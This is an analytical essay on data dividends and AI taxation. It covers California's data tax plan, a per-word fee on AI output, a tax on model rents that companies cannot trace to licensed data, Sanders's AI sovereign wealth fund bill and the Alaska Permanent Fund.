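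A firm offering everyone $200 for their data would buy mostly from poorer people, because they tend to ask for less. The experiment does not show why. They may need the money more or mind the loss of privacy less, and only the first explanation fits the EFF's account. Selling to university researchers may also feel safer than selling to a data broker.

The Working Group shared this concern, and its tax avoids the worst of the problem. People don't have to hand over personal data to benefit, and those who stay off the internet can use the same schools and wifi as everyone else. The tax also gives firms some reason to delete the records of people they no longer serve.

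The cooperatives bring the problem back, however, because the plan suggests that members might choose between them according to how they weigh privacy against profit, and on the evidence above, poorer people would be more likely to choose profit. The state would also gain a financial interest in companies continuing to store data. If Californians persuaded companies to stop storing their data, the money for schools would fall, just as tobacco tax revenue falls when people stop smoking. The EFF's complaint that surveillance would continue unchecked therefore applies to the tax too, though less strongly, because the tax at least makes surveillance more expensive.

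### Whether users measure dependence on data

The plan assumes that the number of users is a fair measure of how far a firm relies on data. The Working Group checked this with figures from comScore, a company that measures web audiences, and found that revenue rises steeply and regularly with the number of users. This shows that firms with more users are bigger, but not how much of their revenue comes from data. A firm may have many customers because it sells a common product such as bread.

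Suppose a social network and a supermarket chain each hold records on 20 million Californians. The network earns $110 a year from each person, about what Facebook made in advertising per American user in 2018, for a total of $2.2 billion. By Shapiro's method, data produce $1.14 billion of that. The supermarket sells each customer $1,000 of groceries a year, or $20 billion in all, and its loyalty cards add 1 percent, or $200 million, to its sales.

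| | Social network | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that data produce | $1.14 billion | $200 million |
| Tax at 1% of revenue | $22 million | $200 million |
| Share of data revenue taken | 1.9% | 100% |
| Tax at $1.10 per user | $22 million | $22 million |
| Share of data revenue taken | 1.9% | 11% |

The two firms have the same number of users, so they fall into the same bracket. A tax on revenue would take all the money the supermarket makes from its data and hardly any of the network's. A charge per user is less unfair but still falls about six times as heavily on the supermarket. A company like Amazon would face this problem. Shapiro noted in Washington Monthly that Amazon's basic business does not depend on profits from data, although its earnings from data more than doubled between 2016 and 2018. The group had promised a lower burden for firms that don't rely on private data,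 giving the example of a car dealer that uses data to schedule appointments. The dealer escapes because it is small, so the example doesn't apply to a large retailer.

Counting users also doesn't account for how much a firm knows about each of them. A newsletter with a million email addresses counts the same as a search engine with ten years of queries from a million people. A firm owes nothing extra for learning more about a user it has already paid for.

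The group used the privacy act's definition of a user, which covers any lasting identifier, including a cookie or a device. One person with a phone, a laptop and a tablet could count as three users. A website with 137 new visitors a day would meet the act's threshold of 50,000 devices a year. For ride-hailing firms, the group counted passengers as users but treated drivers as employees, so the tax would not count the people whose records Driver's Seat was selling to transport agencies.

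The measure works worst for companies that build language models. They train their models on text from people who may never visit their websites, and a company that sells its model to a few thousand businesses might have hardly any registered users. The group wanted to include every identifiable person in a dataset, which would in principle cover the people who wrote the text, but someone would have to count the Californians who had written some part of trillions of words. By the time Vincent revised the scheme in 2026, these companies had become the main subject of the debate.

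The group had a legal reason for choosing a broad tax over a tax on advertising revenue, which would have suited the social network better and would not have applied to the supermarket. The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids states to tax electronic commerce in ways they do not tax the same business offline. The group's defense was that its tax would apply to any company that collects customer data, online or not. That defense becomes weaker as a state targets online platforms more precisely.

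### What Sacramento did instead

In 2024 a bill by state senator Steve Glazer proposed a "data extract fee" on companies that earn more than $2.5 billion a year from advertising to Californians, which meant Google, Amazon and Meta. It would have raised about $1 billion a year, or $25 a resident, with half going to tax credits for reporters' salaries and 40 percent to schools. The bill was close to what the Working Group had recommended, but it had a better way of determining who should pay and would have raised slightly less than the group's $1.31 billion.

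Newsom would not sign Glazer's bill. Hertzberg, a former legislator who was negotiating on a related bill to make platforms pay for news, said the governor regarded both bills as taxes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* (2024). The state made a deal with Google instead. California would contribute $70 million over five years and Google about $173 million, mostly for news organisations. The combined $243 million is about what Glazer's fee would have raised in three months.

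According to the column, "nothing came of" the data dividend. One major reason was that the companies lobbied against it, running advertisements that called the fee an "internet tax". But Newsom had also promised a share of the companies' wealth without saying how the state would get it, and the practical proposals that followed were nearly all taxes. In 2026 he took up AI and public ownership, looking at how the public could receive a share as an owner.

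## A fee on AI output and a tax on unexplained capability

Counting users, as California's planners proposed, works badly for companies whose models learned from people who never visited their websites. Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, later proposed a fee on every word an AI model produces. In June 2026, Nicholas Vincent, who helped write the California plan, proposed a tax on part of the profit from capable models, except where a company can show that it obtained the data behind them fairly.

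### A tenth of a cent a word

The policy in Raghavan and Schneier's *The AI Dividend* (2023) would charge any organisation with more than $10 million in yearly revenue a fee when its AI generates text, images or other content. In an essay of the same name, also posted on Schneier's blog, they suggested starting at $0.001 a word. Companies would owe the fee even on free services. They would pay it monthly into a fund at the Commerce Department, which would distribute all the money each quarter, less at most 1 percent for administration. The policy gives equal shares to all American adults, while the essay gives them to every resident.

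Raghavan and Schneier compare the fund to Alaska's and also give practical reasons for equal shares. Nobody can tell whose writing a model drew on for a particular answer, and paying people by the word would encourage them to churn out worthless text or have an AI do it.

In return for the fee, companies would get a licence to train on public data. A service would be exempt only if it used no public data and the creators of its private data had granted the rights for AI use when they made the data. A company would therefore still owe the full fee if it trained on a novelist's old books under licence or on a single public web page.

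In 2023 they expected the fee to pay each person a couple of hundred dollars a year. For 340 million residents, that would require about $68 billion a year, or a fee on 68 trillion words. AI use has grown greatly since then. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that nearly 32 billion tokens a minute pass through Google's APIs, the connections that let other companies' software use its models.

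Most of those tokens are input from customers, and the fee applies only to output. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. The average request had grown to more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output. More than half of the use came from outside the United States, so counting half as American slightly overstates the American share.

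| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens through Google's APIs | 16.8 quadrillion a year |
| Output, at 400 of every 6,400 tokens | 1.05 quadrillion tokens |
| Words, at three-quarters of a word per token | 790 trillion |
| Fee at $0.001 a word | $790 billion |
| American half | $394 billion |
| Payment to each of 340 million residents | $1,160 |

Google could not pay this. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in $127.6 billion from all its businesses in the third quarter of 2026 (Li 2026, *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*), or about $510 billion a year at that pace. The fee on Google's API traffic alone would take 77 percent of that. Across all its services, including its own products such as Search, Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026 (Pichai 2026, *I/O 2026*). On the same assumptions, the American fee on that volume would be $900 billion a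 year.

The calculation assumes that Google's customers resemble OpenRouter's and that the hidden reasoning a model does before it answers counts as output. If only 2 percent of Google's API tokens were subject to the fee, the payment would fall to about $370 per resident. Fees from other AI companies would add to the payment.

A much bigger assumption is that people would keep using AI as much as they do now. Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-priced Google model, costs $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, according to *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). At those prices, OpenRouter's average request costs 2.4 cents. Its 400 tokens of output come to about 300 words, so the fee would add 30 cents and make the request 13.5 times as expensive. If Google passed on the whole fee and its American customers kept their total spending constant, they would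 make 93 percent fewer requests. The fee would then raise about $29 billion, or $86 a resident, instead of $1,160.

Raghavan and Schneier expected the objection and argued that a fee of even 100 times the cost of generating text with ChatGPT would be affordable for most uses, because people are so much more expensive. That is right for a letter somebody wants to send, since a dollar for 1,000 words is far less than a human writer would charge, but not for text that nobody reads. An AI agent that generates ten million tokens to repair a program would cost $150 at Neon's price, plus $7,500 in fees.

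The revenue threshold has a similar problem. A startup that earned $10.1 million by selling output at Neon's price would owe about $505 million, while one that earned $9.9 million would owe nothing. The $10 million threshold is also low for a plan aimed at "Big Tech".

A fee set as a percentage of the price would avoid both absurdities, because it could never exceed what the customer paid. But a 5 percent fee on what Americans would spend on Google's APIs at Neon's prices would raise about $1.6 billion a year, or less than $5 per resident. The payments in the table are large because they are based on a rate that has little to do with the price of AI output.

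The fee also measures use of AI more than use of data. Two companies that trained on the same web pages would owe very different amounts if one model gave long answers and the other gave short ones. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists token taxes among the taxes on AI companies and their products, separately from data taxes. Someone could support a token tax without believing that anybody is owed for data. A 2026 bill takes roughly this approach and would spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

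### Taxing capability that a company cannot explain

Vincent bases his proposal on training data instead. Every known way of building a powerful model depends on large amounts of data. Even methods that use AI-generated text depend on data people made, because the earlier models learned from it. He therefore wants the law to presume that part of the profit from a capable model comes from the data commons, unless the company proves otherwise. He wrote after Senator Bernie Sanders called for public ownership of AI companies, and he hoped to avoid economists' objections to taxing AI or computing directly.

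The tax would apply to rents, meaning profit beyond what a company needs to make the business worthwhile. In Vincent's example, a model earns $10 billion a year in rents and the law presumes that 50 percent of that comes from the commons, so $5 billion is taxable. If the company shows that half of the data contribution behind the model's abilities came from licensed or otherwise properly governed sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. He offers the 50 percent only as a starting point.

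The size of the presumption would depend on how well the model performs in tests, so a more capable model would need more evidence to escape the tax. A company would file:

- a datasheet listing the sources it trained on;
- the status of each source, such as licensed, made in-house, in the public domain or controlled by a data union;
- records that prove the status, such as contracts;
- details of how it used each source, including its proportion in the mixture, how often the model read it and at what stage of training;
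- experiments showing how much each source mattered to the abilities in question.

Independent auditors would measure the model's capability, review the file and decide how much of the data the file accounts for. Vincent suggests they start by sorting evidence into tiers instead of calculating exact scores. Tax authorities would set the rules, a public board would maintain the technical standards and courts would settle disputes. He thinks the extra paperwork would be modest because European rules already require AI companies to provide similar information.

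The experiments are the weakest part of the file because the same results can support very different tax bills. Suppose a model trained on licensed books and public web pages scores 80 on a test, and would score 60 if trained on either source alone. The company can say that the books alone account for three-quarters of the score, leaving $1.25 billion of the $5 billion taxable. The tax authority can answer that removing the books lowers the score by only 20 points, so they explain a quarter of it and $3.75 billion is taxable. The Shapley value gives each source half the credit, so $2.5 billion is taxable.

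Those figures also assume the test scores are reliable, even though the company would run most of the experiments itself, on smaller models. Vincent accepts that attribution will always be imperfect. His scheme needs less precision than individual payments would, since it only has to separate properly obtained data from the rest. The law would still have to pick one of the three rules, and the choice could triple the tax.

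Capability is also an uncertain guide to data use. A company that found a better training method would get a more capable model from the same data, and the law would presume that it had taken more from the commons. Companies would also want their models to do badly in the official tests while advertising how good they are. As a possible remedy, Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest deciding what is taxable partly from companies' own marketing claims. They warn that most technical definitions and thresholds for AI are brittle and easy to get around.

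### Who would get the money

Vincent does not give a tax rate. At 21 percent, the federal corporate rate, the company in his example would owe $1.05 billion without any evidence and $525 million with it. It would therefore pay up to $525 million for the licences that halve its bill, even if it could legally use the data without them. A data union could then negotiate even with a company that had no reason to fear a strike, much as it could under the California plan's tax credit for cooperatives.

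The remaining tax would come to about $1.50 for each American. Even if the state took the whole $2.5 billion, that would come to about $7 each.

The $525 million the company saves could go to very different people. Licences mostly benefit the owners of large collections, such as publishers and stock-photo libraries, whereas the tax would go into a public fund. The better Vincent's incentives worked, the less money would reach the fund, and the result could be more unequal than if every company had paid the tax. He hopes data unions and trusts would share in the licensing money, but existing unions are far too small to supply much of a leading model's data.

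He also leaves open what counts as fair acquisition. A contract clearly qualifies, but buying a second-hand book may not, although one judge has ruled that buying a copy is enough to make training on it lawful. If auditors accepted that standard, a company could reduce its tax by buying used books, and the authors would get nothing.

### How companies would respond

Raghavan and Schneier's fee would burden free services most. A user who generated 500 words a day with a free chatbot would cost its owner about $180 a year in fees, more than Facebook earned from each North American user in the late 2010s. The company would have to charge users, limit their use or shorten the answers. Vincent's tax would not apply to a free service until somebody made money from it.

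If companies passed the fee on, heavy users would pay most of it, while everyone would receive the same dividend. A person who used half as much AI as average would pay half the average fee and receive more than they paid. That would reduce inequality if richer people use AI more. The fee could still hurt a small business that relies on cheap AI, and Faivre and Cen warn that such costs can fall on poorer users and smaller firms.

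Both taxes give companies a reason to train on synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models. Raghavan and Schneier thought synthetic data would almost certainly give worse results. They did not say whether their fee would apply to text that a company generates for its own use. If it did, a synthetic training set as large as Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $11 billion in fees. Otherwise, a company might claim that a model trained on this text had used no public data. Vincent would close this gap by giving synthetic data the same status as the model that produced it, so text from a model with half its training data accounted for would count as half accounted for.

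Moving abroad would help a company much less under the fee, because the fee depends on where customers use the AI. Raghavan and Schneier would charge foreign providers from the first dollar of revenue, so that American companies could not use foreign subsidiaries to avoid the fee. The drawback is that a tiny Canadian startup would pay a fee that an American company of the same size would not.

Profit is easier to move. In Vincent's example, the company could set up a subsidiary in a low-tax country, give it a dataset and pay it $3 billion a year to license that data. The company's reported rents would fall from $10 billion to $7 billion, and it could show auditors a contract for the payments. Vincent therefore wants authorities to check the prices in such deals, as they already do for other payments within a group of companies. He would also tie the tax to where a model earns its money, regardless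 of where it was trained.

### Where in the supply chain a data tax should fall

Faivre and Cen compare where a government could tax the use of creative work. Some companies collect training data, others develop models, and others, called deployers, build the models into products. A tax on collectors might not reach the AI companies that profit most from people's work. A tax on deployers would only indirectly discourage companies from taking the data and would leave collectors untaxed.

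A token tax is charged near the end of this chain. Faivre and Cen point out that it doesn't cover training, and that companies may avoid it by developing models in-house. Raghavan and Schneier would partly address this by making a company that sells its model to another pay for everything the buyer generates with it. The seller would then need to know how many words the buyer generated. Another commenter on Schneier's blog expected every phone and computer to run some AI, which would make counting hopeless.

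Vincent would tax whoever profits from a model, even if somebody else trained it. But the developer has the evidence, so a company that runs another firm's freely available model may not know what went into it, and would then pay the full presumptive tax. That could be useful, because customers would prefer models whose developers had published datasheets.

Another option is to tax training directly. Faivre and Cen mention charging for the number of non-synthetic training samples, which would push companies towards synthetic data. They also suggest tax credits for companies that pay creators, and note that the form of the credit would matter. A credit based on the sum paid would favour a few large deals, while one based on the number of creators paid would favour many small payments. Vincent's rule credits data according to how much they improved the model, regardless of who was paid, so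 it would probably favour large deals too.

They do not recommend one tax over another, but they generally advise taxing close to the harmful activity to change behaviour and close to profit to share out gains. By that test, Vincent's tax suits a data dividend better than a fee per word does. Its credits also give companies a reason to change how they get their data. The fee would be much easier to collect, and a government that mainly wanted revenue from companies with few reported profits might still prefer it, at a far lower rate.

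### The world's data and one country's dividend

Readers objected almost at once that Raghavan and Schneier would pay Americans for data that came from everywhere. In a short response, also titled *The AI Dividend*, a blogger wrote, "On the internet, the public is global," and argued that where a company takes the data should matter more than where people use the model. Several commenters on Schneier's blog, some outside the United States, said the same.

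Raghavan and Schneier had already argued that American data are the most valuable in models used in America, and that other countries could charge fees of their own. The first point is doubtful for a language that many countries share, since a British or Indian programmer's answer on a forum helps an American user as much as an American's would. Under the second, each government would collect according to how much AI its people use. If the whole world adopted the fee and nobody used AI any less, the $394 billion from outside the United States in the calculation above would give the nearly 8 billion people there about $50 each, while Americans would get $1,160 each. Such a scheme might narrow the gap between rich and poor Americans while widening the gap between Americans and everyone else.

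Vincent agrees that the data commons crosses borders and finds a single world fund morally attractive, but he thinks a federation is more realistic. National or regional funds would collect the tax, and treaties, or agreements among a smaller group of countries, would send part of it to global public goods and to institutions that maintain the commons. He hopes international cooperation on AI safety could make this easier, because the auditors who test models for danger could also review the evidence about data.

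A country where AI companies earn a lot would have little financial reason to share under such a treaty. The members would also have to agree on a formula for dividing the money. The companies' datasheets would give them a record of the sources, and often the languages, that a model learned from, which a fee per word cannot. Dividing the money by source would send most of it to countries whose people have put a lot of text online. Dividing it by population would do more for poor countries, but the payments would no longer depend on who supplied the data.

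## Public ownership of AI companies

A fee on words or a tax on rents takes some of an AI company's earnings but leaves its shareholders in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half the shares. On 18 June 2026 he released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill under which large AI companies would give stock to a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. The fund, rather than individuals, would hold the shares on the public's behalf, and it could pay each person in the country the same sum every year. Anthropic's staff once discussed a different approach, giving people shares in proportion to the data they supplied.

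The bill's findings justify this with the argument from common inheritance. They describe AI as "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", including books, songs, conversations and computer code. They also accuse "a small number of oligarchs" of having essentially stolen the work of hundreds of millions of people. Compensation for theft would normally go to the victims, many of whom live abroad, but the fund would pay Americans, including babies whose work was not used. Equal payments fit the inheritance argument better than the theft argument, but neither explains why the public's share should be half.

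### Which companies would owe the tax

A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and computers for them, robots that use AI, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used to train the best models of 2023. When Sanders previewed the plan in early June, Fortune (2026) described it as a way for every American to own a piece of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The text covers far more companies, including Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell, according to *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason whose headline should say "a year" instead of "a month".

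This breadth fits the bill's justification badly. Dell sells servers, and designing them didn't require the public's writing. If Sanders justified taxing Dell on the grounds that its servers are valuable for running models that learned from the public's work, the same reasoning would require power companies to give up half their stock. The tax also doesn't depend on how a company got its data. A developer that had licensed all its training text would owe as much as one that had copied it all without a license, so the bill gives companies no reason to pay writers or data unions, whereas Vincent's tax would.

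### Half the shares

Companies would pay in newly created stock. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. Giving the Treasury 50 of them would require taking them from their owners, so the company instead creates 100 new shares for the Treasury, which then owns half of the 200 shares. Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but if the company was worth $10 billion, the value of each share falls from $100 million to $50 million.

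The company would have to do this for every class of stock, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes. The bill would override company charters and any shareholder right to vote on new shares. A company that paid too little would owe 60 percent instead of 50.

Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that Sanders told the Senate stock was "far more valuable" than profits. Stock is easier to collect from companies that don't make a profit yet. It is also harder to hide than profits, because a company can shift profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, but a share in the parent company is a claim on the subsidiary's profits too. Sanders's bill would also keep treating a company as American if it moved its legal home abroad while its owners or managers stayed the same. It would do much less about companies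 that started abroad, since the United States could hardly make a Chinese developer issue shares to the Treasury.

Companies with other lines of business would have to spin off the AI part within 90 days, and the fund would take half of that part only. The new company could not own, share a director with or form a joint venture with a company in another line of business, and no such company could own any of it. Read literally, these rules would make Amazon sell its stake in Anthropic. They would also make Google decide within 90 days whether its search engine, which now answers many questions with an AI model, is an AI business. By comparison, AT&T took two years to break itself up after its 1982 settlement with the government.

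### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal, but if every shareholder voted, it would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Since some shareholders never vote, it could usually pass proposals on its own.

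Its representatives on the boards would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when that hurt the company's other owners, who could not sue over it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, Sanders says the American people must be able to slow AI down. This conflicts with his other purpose of paying them from the value of AI companies. If the commission slowed development and share prices fell by 30 percent, the payments would also fall by 30 percent. Someone who mainly wants to slow AI down should therefore not want household incomes to depend on faster development. Reason makes a similar objection, that companies run against their own financial interests won't stay profitable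 enough to support the fund. This overstates the problem, because solvency is one of the five goals and a company can forgo some profit without failing.

### From $7 trillion to $1,000

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations, which implies that the companies together are worth $14 trillion. Neither the press release nor the office's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* lists the companies behind the estimate. The bill would allow the government to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus the cost of running it:

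$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 a person

The payment would rise and fall with share prices. It would also depend on how much of the money Congress spent on health care, education, housing and the environment, which the bill also allows. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) mentions housing alongside dividends.

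| Case | Value of the fund | Paid to people | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 valuations, all paid in cash | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Share prices fall 30% | $4.9 trillion | $245 billion | $720 |
| Share prices fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| Prices hold, half goes to services | $7 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| Prices fall by half, half goes to services | $3.5 trillion | $88 billion | $257 |

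The press release promises that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the people receiving the payments would lose half their money in the third case.

The bill only authorises Congress to spend money on these payments, so Congress would have to pass a spending law before anyone received a cheque.

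It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payment could force the fund to sell its shares. The other source is the dividends that companies pay shareholders. Since the fund would own half the stock, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. Alphabet's revenue is running at about $510 billion a year, and several of the best-known AI companies lose money. If the companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, which would be generous for firms that are still expanding, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 a person.

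The commission could sell shares instead. If it sold 5 percent of the fund's holdings every year, the fund's stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years, and the fund would lose its power to block decisions along the way. The remaining shares could still be worth more in dollars if the companies grew quickly. Sanders would therefore have to give up some control to pay the full dividend, unless AI companies became far more profitable.

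If the full $350 billion did reach people, the payment would be much larger than most proposed data dividends. A family of four would get a little over $4,000, about an eighth of the poverty line for a family that size. The effect on national inequality would still be modest, since the payments would equal about 1.1 percent of American output. Funding them with an equal percentage levy on all incomes would lower the Gini index from 39.1 to about 38.7. Taking the money entirely from the very richest people would have the largest possible effect, but would lower the index only to about 38.0, still far above Finland's.

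### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Sanders and most other advocates of a public stake in AI point to Alaska. The state owns the land above much of its oil and charges companies for the right to pump it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of that income into a permanent fund whose principal the legislature cannot spend. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world, and has grown to more than $89 billion. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend out of the earnings.

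The bill's findings list Alaska's recent payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The payments fell because politicians reduced them, not because the fund shrank. Until 2016 the state followed a formula based on five years of earnings. Since then, governors and legislators have set the amount each year, and Alaska's supreme court confirmed in 2017 that they could. Sanders's bill would also leave Congress free to set the amount.

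Alaska now draws about 5 percent of the fund's value each year, the same rate as in the bill. That is roughly $4.5 billion, or $6,000 for each of the state's 740,000 residents. In 2025 Alaska gave each resident $1,000 and spent most of the rest on public services. If Congress divided the AI money in the same proportions, each American would get about $170.

Alaska also bases its draw on a five-year average, whereas the bill uses a one-year average. If AI shares halved and stayed at that level, Sanders's payment would halve within about a year. Under a five-year average, the first payment afterward would drop by only about a tenth, which would give families time to adjust.

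The evidence on the dividend's effects is fairly encouraging. Researchers at the University of Alaska Anchorage have estimated that it keeps 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty in a typical year, or 2 to 3 percent of the population. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a blend of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividends began. They found that the dividend did not change the proportion of people with jobs, though it raised the proportion working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people did work less, but recipients' spending created jobs for others.

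A payment of $1,000 would be about the same size as Alaska's, so there is little reason to expect many Americans to stop working. It might not have the same effect on spending, because Alaska's dividend brings in new money from oil buyers and investments outside the state. A national fund would mostly move money from American shareholders to other Americans. Total spending would still rise somewhat, because people with little money spend more of each extra dollar than rich people do.

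### Where data differ from oil

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned, and Leddy reports his view that Sanders's plan departs from this model. The United States has never owned OpenAI. Sanders can reply only by claiming that the public owns something the companies used, and the bill's findings call AI itself "a public resource". The claim is easier to make about the data commons, but much of the commons consists of books and articles with private owners, whom AI companies sometimes pay.

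Oil also gets used up, so a state that puts its oil money into a fund leaves later generations something in place of the oil. A forum post is still there after a company trains a model on it. The public loses something only if the model damages what produced the post, for instance if programmers stop answering one another's questions or lose their jobs. A data dividend therefore resembles payment for damage, or a share of a windfall, more than proceeds from selling an asset.

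Sanders's AI fund would be riskier than Alaska's in one respect, because it would hold shares in a single industry. Alaska invested its oil money around the world, so its dividend doesn't collapse when oil prices do. The bill would not let the AI fund sell its shares and buy safer assets just to steady payments, unless the commission decided to.

A fund concentrated in AI companies may insure workers against losing their jobs to AI better than a fund spread across the whole economy. If AI succeeds and replaces many workers, AI companies would probably be worth more, and the payments would rise when people needed them. If AI disappoints, the payments would fall, but more people would still have their jobs. The insurance is imperfect, because a translator could lose her work to a cheap model whose maker never earns much.

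### Other ways for the public to own a share

AI companies had proposed public funds before Sanders wrote his bill. OpenAI called for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", and Anthropic suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. The bill cites both as evidence that industry leaders support such a fund, along with Elon Musk's call for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque. This overstates the evidence, because Musk's cheques don't require a fund, and wanting citizens to have a stake in AI doesn't mean agreeing to give up half the company and separate it from its parent within 90 days.

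President Trump also wanted the government to own a stake in AI companies. His February 2025 executive order called for a sovereign wealth fund but did not cite AI as a reason. DeHaven points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. The administration has nevertheless taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, in industries including steel and computer chips, according to the American Action Forum. In June 2026 it was reportedly negotiating over a share of OpenAI, although the two sides had not settled the details (Chen, 2026). A Reuters article published by BNN Bloomberg the next month, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), cited a Financial Times report that the company had discussed giving the government 5 percent.

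Such a stake would bring the public much less money than the Sanders bill. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, and spending 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $7 a year. Even if every company included in Sanders's $14 trillion figure gave up 5 percent, each American would receive only about $103 a year.

How the government gets its shares may matter as much as how many it gets. A company that negotiates its own gift of shares can expect something in return, such as a contract or lenient regulation, and a small rival cannot afford to match the gift. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call a tax "the best way to secure the public's standing as a co-owner of AI". An advantage of a tax is that every company above the threshold owes the same percentage, regardless of its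 owners' relationship with the president.

James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, made an "AI dividend" part of his campaign. KSAT's *James Talarico rolls out economic agenda* (2026) describes it as a stake in American AI companies for every US citizen, while Knight's *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (2026) describes it as a share of the companies' profits. Talarico told a crowd in Arlington that if AI companies used people's collective intellectual property, "we want our royalty checks". Royalties usually pay people for what they contributed, but his would go equally to all citizens, which treats the intellectual property as a shared inheritance.

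Talarico won in November and will be the first Democrat Texas has elected to the Senate since 1988, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. His victory adds a senator who has promised an AI dividend, but it is weak evidence that voters wanted one, because his platform also included a higher minimum wage, child care, medical debt relief and help for first-time home buyers.

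RadicalxChange would let companies keep their shares. Its 2026 essay on AI ownership proposes a public licence whose price each company would set itself. The idea goes back to Posner and Weyl's *Radical Markets*, and its supporters call it partial common ownership. The holder of an asset declares its value, pays a yearly percentage of that figure to the public, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Suppose the fee is 5 percent and a company's licence is worth $100 billion. If the company declares the full value, it pays $5 billion a year. If it declares $60 billion, it saves $2 billion a year but could have to sell the licence for $40 billion less than it is worth.

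With this fee, nobody has to estimate how much data contributed to the company's success, and the public receives cash without having to sell anything. If companies declared their true values, a fee of 2.5 percent on companies worth $14 trillion would raise $350 billion, the same as Sanders's payout. But the fee depends on a real threat of purchase. A company does best by declaring its true value only if the fee rate equals the yearly chance that somebody would pay more than that value. Very few buyers could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to buy a leading AI developer, and the government would probably refuse some of those who could, such as a company controlled by a foreign state. If the real chance of an offer is 1 percent a year and the fee is 2.5 percent, the company will understate its value and the public will receive less. The fee would also be due in cash, which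 would be difficult to pay for a company that has raised billions from investors but hasn't made a profit.

### Effects on investment

The American Action Forum argues that government directors would slow innovation and that the government would start favoring particular companies, but it doesn't estimate the damage. The bill's treatment of new shares would cause harm that is easier to calculate.

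Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but after the first payment the company would have to give the fund one free share for every new share it issued to anyone else. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund and half by private owners. The company sells $10 billion of new shares and builds a data centre that is worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $110 billion. The fund must own half, or $55 billion, and the new investors own the $10 billion they paid for. That leaves $45 billion for the original private owners, who have lost $5 billion even though the data centre was worth what it cost. It would have to be worth $20 billion for them to break even.

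If the company borrowed the $10 billion, its private owners would lose nothing. AI companies would therefore borrow more and sell fewer shares, making them more likely to fail if the boom ended. Paying employees in stock would also cost twice as much, since the bill counts those shares as new.

Sanders could fix this by having the fund buy its half of new shares at the market price. In the example, the fund would put in $5 billion, new investors would put in the other $5 billion, and the original owners would keep their $50 billion. The fund would then have less to pay out in years when companies were raising a lot of money.

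The initial levy is different because a surprise tax on existing wealth can't discourage the investment that created it. This is the best economic argument for taking stock now, but it doesn't apply to companies that have yet to reach $200 million. If a founder expects her company to be worth $4 billion when it crosses that threshold, private owners would keep only $2 billion, so investors would pay her less from the beginning. She would also have a strong reason to stop growing just below the threshold or to sell to a larger company that has already paid.

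Lower investor expectations would also reduce the fund's value. The $7 trillion is based on prices that investors set when they expected to own all of each company and to have directors who worked for them. If the separation rules and the new directors reduced the companies' value by a third, the payment would fall to about $690, before any ordinary market slump.

### Whether the tax would be lawful

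*Reason* calls the plan a seizure of property, and the companies' lawyers would say the same in court. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop. A company forced to hand over half its stock could argue that its case is at least as strong.

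The government would answer that this is a tax, and that courts almost never treat taxes as takings. It could add that the new shares belonged to no one before the company created them, but this argument is weak because the existing owners lose exactly as much value as they would if the government took half their shares.

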